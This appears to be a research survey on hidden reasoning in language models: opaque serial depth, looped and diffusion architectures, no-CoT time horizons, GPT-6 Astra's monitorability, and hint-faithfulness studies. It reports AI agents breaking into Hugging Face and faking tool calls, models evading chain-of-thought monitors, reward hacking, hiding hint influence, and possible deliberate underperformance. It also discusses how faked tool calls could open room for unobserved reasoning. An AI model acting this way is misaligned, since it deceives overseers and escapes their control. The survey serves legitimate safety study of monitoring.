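No open model that uses a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The Redwood researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. NLS depth generally follows the number of layers closely, but they discuss two exceptions.

Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly normalizes 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure has no learned weights and handles very little information, so it could hardly contain hidden reasoning. The researchers call the model's high score a flaw in their definition. Ignoring these steps makes the longest path 25 percent shorter.

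The researchers are more concerned about Kimi-K3. Some of its layers update a hidden state as they move through the text, though calculating these updates in parallel keeps the added depth moderate. But they think the model would be more worrying if it had reached the same depth by stacking ordinary layers. Path length doesn't distinguish well between these cases because it ignores how much computation happens at each step. The researchers suggest weighting paths by how much computation they involve, but they haven't developed such a measure.

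In open models, NLS depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Under a standard rule for efficient training, that parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root of compute. If compute continues to increase fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and double every three to four years.

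Reports that OpenAI's Astra model reuses its layers had alarmed safety experts, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI's Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out an enormous jump, but a doubling would still equal more than three years of growth at the usual rate. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose adjustable depth OpenAI had temporarily set low.

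### Human time as a measure of unwritten reasoning

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time when it has to answer immediately. Researchers collect tasks with known or estimated human times, record which ones the model solves, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

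Greenblatt applied this method to easy mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every nine months. The model itself estimated how long humans would take, so an error in those estimates would directly shift the result.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra in September on 37 benchmarks from Think Fast, a suite the same researchers published in June. The benchmarks cover mathematics, puzzles, programming, strategy and the detection of sabotage. Of these, 31 require a short answer and six require a longer output. The researchers told Astra not to plan or check its work and to give the final answer as its first token. They confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens.

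Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks. The suite had too few long tasks to show the task length at which Astra's success rate fell to half, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

| Benchmarks used for the curve | Length solved 50% of the time | Length solved 80% of the time |
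|---|---|---|
| 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 1.0 minute |
| 31 with short answers, plus 10 imaginary | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| All 37, plus 10 imaginary | 25.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The imaginary tasks change the 50 percent horizon by a factor of eight or more. The curve fitted to the real short-answer tasks is implausibly flat, since it implies that Astra could immediately solve about 27 percent of tasks that take people 96 hours. But one reader objected that the data didn't support assuming total failure on the long tasks either. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku, where it scored 31 percent.

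They also varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, which gave median estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate. They concluded that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and note that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics.

The 80 percent horizon is much more stable, at one to two minutes in all four versions. It may also be more relevant to hidden planning, because a model that fails half the time would often make a mistake that reveals the planning.

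Averaging over benchmarks also hides large differences between them. Among the 16 benchmarks with a usable curve of their own, Astra's median estimates range from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's recorded actions whether it is committing sabotage. The middle estimates are about two to three minutes. The spread is probably large because human time is an imprecise measure of serial reasoning. People need a long time to read a record of an agent's actions, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel. KenKen involves little reading but many deductions that depend on one another.

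Comparing results within one subject avoids some of this problem. At Greenblatt's rate of growth, a horizon of 3.5 minutes in December 2025 would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. Astra's horizon on competition mathematics was 15 minutes from the fitted curve, and the median across resamples of the data was 24 minutes. Both estimates suggest faster growth than before, although the models come from different companies and the problems may not be equally difficult.

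### Getting a model to try without writing

Behavioural measures also depend on how researchers get the model to answer. The Redwood researchers point out that a model told to answer immediately may not try hard, or may deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning it for the task could reveal its abilities, but too much would teach it new ones. The Astra test used a different instruction from earlier tests because the new one was better at getting immediate answers, so comparisons with earlier models are less certain.

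Even adding meaningless text to a prompt can change a model's accuracy. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation in parallel, or they may just change how the model interprets the request. But on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points.

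### Seven times as many steps

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) counts computational steps instead of human time. Each prompt assigns small numbers to variables, then changes them in a long series of lines such as "b = b - d". The model has to state the final value of one variable. The 50 percent horizon is the number of lines at which the model gets half the answers right.

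GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of the next best OpenAI model. Since OpenAI had said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Baert concluded that depth is a poor proxy for how much serial reasoning a model can do without a chain of thought.

Baert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step. Whole-number division makes this easier because it often gives the same small result for many different inputs, so the earlier lines hardly affect the answer. Baert wrote two new versions of the test without multiplication or division, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

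The gap doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because the number of steps a network can do doesn't have to grow in proportion to its depth. A series of swaps is a list of permutations, which a network can combine in pairs. According to the formula Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experiments, going from 12 layers to 24 raises the longest list a network can handle from about 55 permutations to about 310. Doubling the depth could therefore allow several times as many steps on this kind of task, if training teaches the network to use the extra layers.

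Baert offers another explanation. OpenAI hasn't specified whether its figure covers the computation for one token or a whole trace, and in some designs with repeated layers the two can be very different.

### How low the limit would have to be

Even an agreed depth figure leaves open how much depth is too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold proposed by the researcher Fabien Roger. A model would no longer rely mainly on text if it could perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through recognizable words. Roger counts about 400 such operations in one forward pass of GPT-3, so the threshold would allow 250 passes between words. The Redwood formula gives a much higher figure for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and a text length of 2,048:

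96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 8,064.

Counted this way, the same threshold would allow only 12 passes.

Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted in the essay, doubts that a limit anywhere near this high would help. He consulted experts on circuit complexity and reported that they agree a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much. He considers a depth in the hundreds (which the essay takes to mean hundreds of layers) "a fake bound".

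How much hidden reasoning is dangerous also depends on what a model would need it for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and faked some of their tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. The essay argues that within a single forward pass, a model only has to find a way to fake its tool calls, not work out a complete escape plan, because the faked calls could then give it room to reason unobserved. It suggests that a network twice as deep as GPT-4 probably couldn't devise a robust strategy of this kind, but one 10 or 20 times as deep might.

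## Architectures that let more reasoning stay hidden

An ordinary transformer can return a result from its last layer to its first only by writing it as a token. Several newer designs add another route, so the model can do more serial computation between readable tokens. The amount of extra computation depends on what the network passes from step to step.

| Design | What passes from one step to the next | Longest computation between readable points |
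|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A written token | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer | Hidden numbers from loop to loop, then a written token | One forward pass, including all its loops |
| Continuous thoughts | The last layer's numbers in place of a token | One pass per thought, plus the pass that writes the next word |
| Invented tokens | Symbols with no meaning in any human language | All the passes between ordinary words |
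| Full-bandwidth transformer | A written token together with the last layer's numbers | The whole answer |
| Text diffusion | A draft of a whole passage, with extra numbers for each position | One revision if people can read the drafts, all the revisions if they can't |

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. The network has only eight layers. The first two convert the text into internal vectors, the middle four run in a loop, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 loops, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

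Each loop passes a list of 5,280 numbers to the next for every position in the text. The block starts from random numbers, which encourages the network to settle on the same result whatever those numbers are. It also receives the original input again on every loop, because without that input the result would depend only on the starting numbers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, around an average of 32, so that the finished model could run with few loops or many.

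More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use. Extra loops kept helping on school mathematics problems after they had stopped helping on questions that need less reasoning. The method also needs no worked solutions as training data, which removes one of the main reasons for producing synthetic CoT data. Geiping and colleagues hope it can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

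Opaque serial depth rises almost in proportion to the number of loops. The Redwood formula for ordinary transformers, which is only a rough guide here, gives the eight layers a depth of about 650 when they run once on a text of 4,096 tokens. The depth is about 10,700 with 32 loops and about 21,000 with 64, which this model can also use. That is more than 30 times the depth of a single run. The count starts again once the model writes a token, because the loops carry nothing extra from one token to the next.

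Larger looped models have used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature survey in which the highest average number of loops at this scale or above is still 32. Ouro, a 2025 model, uses four loops, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of experiments, small looped networks got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilized version could train with 12.

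Loops also require time and memory (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). This gives developers a reason to use fewer of them, though that reason could weaken as the engineering improves.

### Feeding back numbers instead of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought"), a method in which the model switches between a language mode and a latent mode. In language mode, it writes ordinary tokens. In latent mode, the last layer's activations become the next input directly, so the information passed between steps is no longer limited to the 17 bits a token can carry.

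Training begins with written solutions and removes the steps in stages, much as in Deng and colleagues' work. At each stage, one or more continuous thoughts replace a written step. The training objective encourages these thoughts to help the model predict the reasoning that follows, not to compress the step they replaced. An overseer therefore can't assume that a continuous thought contains the same information as the written step it replaced.

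When a model produces five continuous thoughts and then a word, it runs six passes in a row with no readable output in between, so its opaque depth is six times the usual. Continuous thoughts also take up space in the model's context, as written tokens do. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with looping, which adds depth without lengthening the sequence.

SoftThinking, a related method, stays closer to the vocabulary. According to *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), it feeds the model an average of the numbers that represent each candidate token, weighted by probability. If the model gives "Paris" 60 percent and "Lyon" 40 percent, its next input is a 60–40 mix of the two. This keeps both options open, and a person can at least list the words in the mix.

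Developers can also add symbols with no prior meaning to the vocabulary and let training determine what they stand for. Such a symbol carries no more information than a word from a vocabulary of the same size, but nobody can look up what it means. The supertokens of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, each stand for a known phrase. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* doesn't count invented symbols as readable, so a hundred of them in a row would amount to a hundred passes of hidden computation, even though every symbol appears on the screen.

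### A word and a hidden state together

A model can also feed hidden numbers back into itself while writing ordinary text. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines each written token with the last layer's numbers and uses the result as the next input. The token gates the transformed hidden numbers, multiplying each by a factor between 0 and 1. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

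Training is the difficult part, because teacher forcing can't supply the hidden numbers. Wang and colleagues approximate them by running a whole text through the network, shifting the last layer's numbers one position to the right, and running the text again with them as additional input. After three passes, the results hardly change.

To save computing power, they used ordinary training for the first 75 percent of the run and added the extra passes only at the end. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3 percent of the training batches fixed this.

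The table shows scores in percent for models with 1 billion parameters, after further training to follow instructions.

| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | With feedback, 400 billion tokens | With feedback and a second pass over the question | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
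| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Pretraining the feedback model took as much computing power as ordinary pretraining on 600 billion tokens, so the comparison with the first column overstates its advantage. But with a second pass over the question, it also beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests.

Feedback often shortened the written reasoning too, but mainly before instruction training and when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary reasoning examples teach the model to write everything out again. If so, CoT training data can keep steps in the text even when the network no longer needs to write them. As a next step, Wang and colleagues suggest training the model on its own shorter reasoning, which could remove this effect.

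They also point out that feedback doesn't change the total serial depth of an answer, which still grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers. But feedback can increase opaque depth, because a computation can now run through the hidden numbers from the first token to the last. Unless people can read those numbers, a 1,000-token answer has roughly 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass, even though the text may look the same.

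This is a limit on what the network could do, but these models had little opportunity to learn long hidden computations because training with three passes covers only two consecutive steps of feedback. Reinforcement learning on long answers might teach such computations. Wang and colleagues discuss how one could do this but did not try it.

### Revising a whole passage at once

Text diffusion models revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. For longer answers, it finishes one block before starting the next. Each revision passes on the current draft and, for every position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens weighted by probability, much like the blends in SoftThinking.

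Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with the matching Gemma 4 model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate drafts and blends | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

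The highest figure applies only if the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces the figure to about a third.

To test which assumption is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed every token with a probability of 3 percent or less from the blends. The model did just as well on programming, mathematics and science tests, so it doesn't seem to need the rest of the blends. They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85 percent of these tokens were guesses at the final text, meaning that they matched or closely resembled a word that ended up within ten positions of them.

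The lower figure therefore describes this model better, although some of the remaining tokens had no obvious meaning. Being able to read each draft also doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. When Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9. A few revisions later, once the reasoning was in place, it corrected the answer to 8, and the finished text shows no sign of the change.

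In another case, the final text omitted a step that the answer depended on. The task was to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see this.

On monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as the matching Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter. But most of these answers took many blocks, and the model has to finish each block before using it to produce the next, as an ordinary model does with tokens. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how Google built this model. The blends consist of word representations by design, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could make the intermediate numbers much harder to read.

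The same calculation gives a depth bound of 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that uses all its parameters for every token. The 26-billion-parameter model uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, but its bound is about 50 percent higher. A mixture-of-experts design therefore doesn't always reduce depth, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought it probably would.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

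The Information's report on Astra, published on September 1, 2026, cited an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. It compared the design to that of Geiping and colleagues and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model uses three or four loops, but OpenAI has not given a number.

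Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's but, as Hashim noted, he did not deny the use of loops. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, wrote that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping. That would confirm that Astra uses loops, but the statements Kahn quotes don't mention them.

OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI and from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

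| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability in OpenAI's test, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT controllability in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics task solved half the time without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In the controllability tests, the model must change the form or content of its reasoning while it solves a problem. Astra could alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer. UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon.

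To measure monitorability, OpenAI had another model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When this monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains and more often wrote none. In most tests, the gap largely closed when both models reasoned at length.

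It remained in two tests. In one, on medical questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but it apparently couldn't hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text.

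OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. But the monitor based these judgments on the chain of thought, so a less informative chain could also have lowered the count. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post from September, raises this objection to several of OpenAI's alignment results. All the Astra figures are for the version that OpenAI released in September, not later ones.

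### Whether looping explains the change

OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to three other causes (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning.

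OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company was "quite confident" that architecture changes were not the cause, and fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalized the chain of thought directly.

*Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have brought the no-CoT time horizon to between five and nine minutes, not 30. It suggests two possible causes besides looping. OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as Anthropic did with some of its models, or the pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

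Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth doesn't rule out a large effect from looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, based on open models, that a network needs 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. UK AISI measured an increase of about 8.6 times from Sol to Astra.

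This calculation is very rough because the estimate has several known weaknesses, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and OpenAI compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's. Given the available figures, looping could have caused much of the increase or almost none. OpenAI could settle the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without.

### The dispute over hidden depth

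Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist according to Tech Brew, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was responding to The Information's report before OpenAI published the system card, and acknowledged that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. He worried most that later models might reason almost entirely in hidden states.

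Greenblatt had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. He argued that agents capable of extensive hidden reasoning could have faked tool calls to build an elaborate false account of what they were doing.

The best reply is that looping poses no special threat at the depth OpenAI describes. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, as does moving to a larger model. A 32-layer network run twice is no deeper than a 64-layer network run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one sabotage test.

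This reply is stronger for Astra than for its successors. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary network has to run the extra layers throughout training and can't add more afterwards. With a looped model, the developer can do most of the training with few loops and then run the model with many more. Several experts told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because competitors might copy and extend the technique.

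Pachocki made his statement to stop other companies from abandoning readable reasoning in the belief that OpenAI had already done so. He writes in his essay that OpenAI has tried not to supervise the chain of thought since its first reasoning model. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users partly so that nobody would press the company to make the reasoning look better. The statement changed some minds, including that of Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He first called the report "very bad if true" and then welcomed the news that the increase in depth seemed minor.

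*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if deeper models perform better, competition will push every company towards greater depth, even those that want their models to stay monitorable. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said where the limit is.

Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of Astra's depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the Korbak et al. paper, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI did so in the system card. The Redwood researchers also want companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, which would let outsiders judge a design without waiting for tests of the finished model.

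Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that readable reasoning is too fragile to rely on, whatever architecture companies choose. If models need less text as they improve, keeping networks shallow will only delay the loss of readable reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to meet OpenAI's current requirements. On this view, researchers should put more effort into methods that read a network's internal numbers directly. Pachocki hopes to combine such methods with chain-of-thought monitoring.

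But those methods aren't ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said after Astra's release that such monitoring has no good substitute. The Hugging Face investigation is an example of what would be lost in the meantime. Limiting depth could at least give researchers more time to develop alternatives.

A few people argue that hidden reasoning could make models safer. When a model chooses a written token, it discards the other options, so training can't pass gradients back through that choice. Developers therefore usually rely on reinforcement learning, which needs a grader. For subjective tasks, such as writing a joke, the grader is often another model, and the model in training may learn to fool it. With continuous thoughts, gradients can flow back through the entire chain of reasoning, so developers could train the model directly on examples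 of good answers, without a grader.

Critics of this proposal reply that developers can pursue the same goal by rewarding a written chain of thought according to how probable it makes the good answer. That may take more computing power, but it keeps the reasoning in text. Training on good answers also doesn't show how the model arrives at them, and a model could give good answers in training for reasons that lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. The proposal is weakest for tasks with many good answers. If the training example is one of thousands of good story ideas, a model that develops a different but equally good one gets little credit.

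## What the written reasoning reveals and what it leaves out

Limiting how much a model can compute without writing helps overseers only if they can learn something from what it writes. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that they can. A model has to write out its reasoning when a task is too hard to finish any other way, and it often does so on easier tasks too.

### Needing to write and tending to write

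The argument from necessity combines the one-way flow of information through the layers with an assumption about language. Because pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, whatever it has to write down should usually be in words people can understand. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. They expect the most severe misbehaviour to require long planning, some of which would have to appear in the text. Their examples include a model copying its own weights to another computer or sabotaging research unnoticed.

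It is unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. As people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, a model could do serious damage with an action that takes little reasoning.

Models tend to write more than they need to, which has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Nobody knows how many of these models needed to write such things down. Those that didn't could stop, for instance if they learn that people read their reasoning. Even a model that needs to write its reasoning down only has to do so until it can do the work in its layers, and GPT-6 Astra can already solve, without writing, some tasks that take people half an hour.

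### Testing what a monitor can learn

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research behind the company's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. They sorted their tests by what the monitor has to work out:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests ask how the model reached its answer, for example whether it used a particular theorem.
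- Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, for example whether the model cheated on a programming task.

In tests, most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's later tests of Astra fit this pattern, since most of its disadvantage in monitorability disappeared when it reasoned at length.

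An intervention test can't show which individual answers a hint changed, so it compares how often the model gives an answer with and without the hint. Suppose a model chooses option A 20 percent of the time without a hint and 80 percent of the time with a hint that points to A. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the answers that match it. If 30 percent of the chains behind those answers reveal the hint's influence, the model's score is 30 percent divided by 75 percent, or 0.4.

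OpenAI also counted how often the monitor correctly reported no influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* omits this figure because a hint can affect a model's reasoning without changing how often it gives a particular answer. But without this figure, a model could get a perfect score by listing everything in the prompt as an influence.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

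The best-known intervention test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

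Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that influenced it. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it fails the last condition. Models can also fail the others, for example by silently correcting mistakes. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

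They also estimated how often researchers overlook this problem. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated the chains as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

Later studies found that models acknowledge hints more often than Anthropic's figures suggest. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The model left the hint out of both its reasoning and its answer in only 11.8 percent of these cases. Many models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its reasoning traces and none of its answers.

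These percentages also depend heavily on the grading method. In *Lie to Me*, one automated method rated 69.7 percent of the responses as faithful and another rated 82.6 percent as faithful. On hints that exploited the model's tendency to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

A later replication with 30 models suggests that the result also depends on whether the hint is correct. All 30 acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. One reason is that a model may fail a question once, then solve it on the next attempt without using the hint, so its failure to mention the hint looks like concealment. Excluding questions that a model had ever solved unaided shrank the gap to 19 points.

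Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse leaving something out with misrepresenting it. A network's computation is spread over many numbers, so any account of it in sentences has to omit a lot. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning. The distinction is fair, but it is little help to an overseer who is looking for the influence that the model left out.

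### Clues that take work to understand

In August 2025, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which argues that the usual hints are too simple. A model can process "the answer is A" within a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. Every model METR tested could do this with all three hints it copied from Anthropic's study.

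METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue, an invented record of a software change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

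METR tested which clues required a chain of thought by having the models solve them without writing out any reasoning. If a model gave the correct solution a probability of 1 percent or less, METR counted the chain as necessary. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 to 16 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful because all the steps are visible, even though the model gave a false account of where they came from. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the use of the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

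METR also tested whether a monitor could detect when a model had used a clue. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The monitor caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well with simple clues that models often failed to mention, perhaps because a correct answer to a hard problem looks suspicious without the work needed to reach it.

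This result would be less impressive if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the monitor would almost always flag it, but would also flag about 38 runs that didn't. The setting was also somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on them. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues.

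### Influences that a necessary chain leaves out

METR's clues required a chain of thought because the clue itself was hard to understand. In other cases, a model may need the chain for its answer but not for the influence that an overseer wants to detect. For example, a model making a diagnosis might have to write out conversions of laboratory values, then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* separates these cases into levels:

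| Level | What has to pass through the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing, because the model may already know the answer |
| 1 | Some of the work needed for the answer |
| 2 | The influence itself, though perhaps spread thinly over steps about other things |
| 3 | Several steps in a row devoted mainly to the influence |

The researchers looked for failures at levels 1 and 2. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. To exclude chains that only justified an answer the model already had, they used cases in which it had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis immediately. They then removed one entry from the record and compared 1,000 chains written with that entry to 1,000 written without it.

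The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 percent. Yet the chains almost never used either entry. A model graded the chains, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

To see how the entry influenced the answer, they took chains written without it and found the point at which the model had settled on a diagnosis. Adding the entry only at that point produced 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the chain, by slightly biasing steps that were about something else. The model did use the text to reach its diagnosis, but a reader could not have seen the entry's influence in it.

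The experiments cover harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show that a model could hide a plan this way. The researchers expect influences to become visible at level 3, if the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to them. METR's harder clues probably belong at level 3, which would explain why the two studies reached such different results.

A more capable monitor can help if the text is merely hard to understand. But as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out, no monitor can use information that the text doesn't contain.

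### Computation over meaningless tokens

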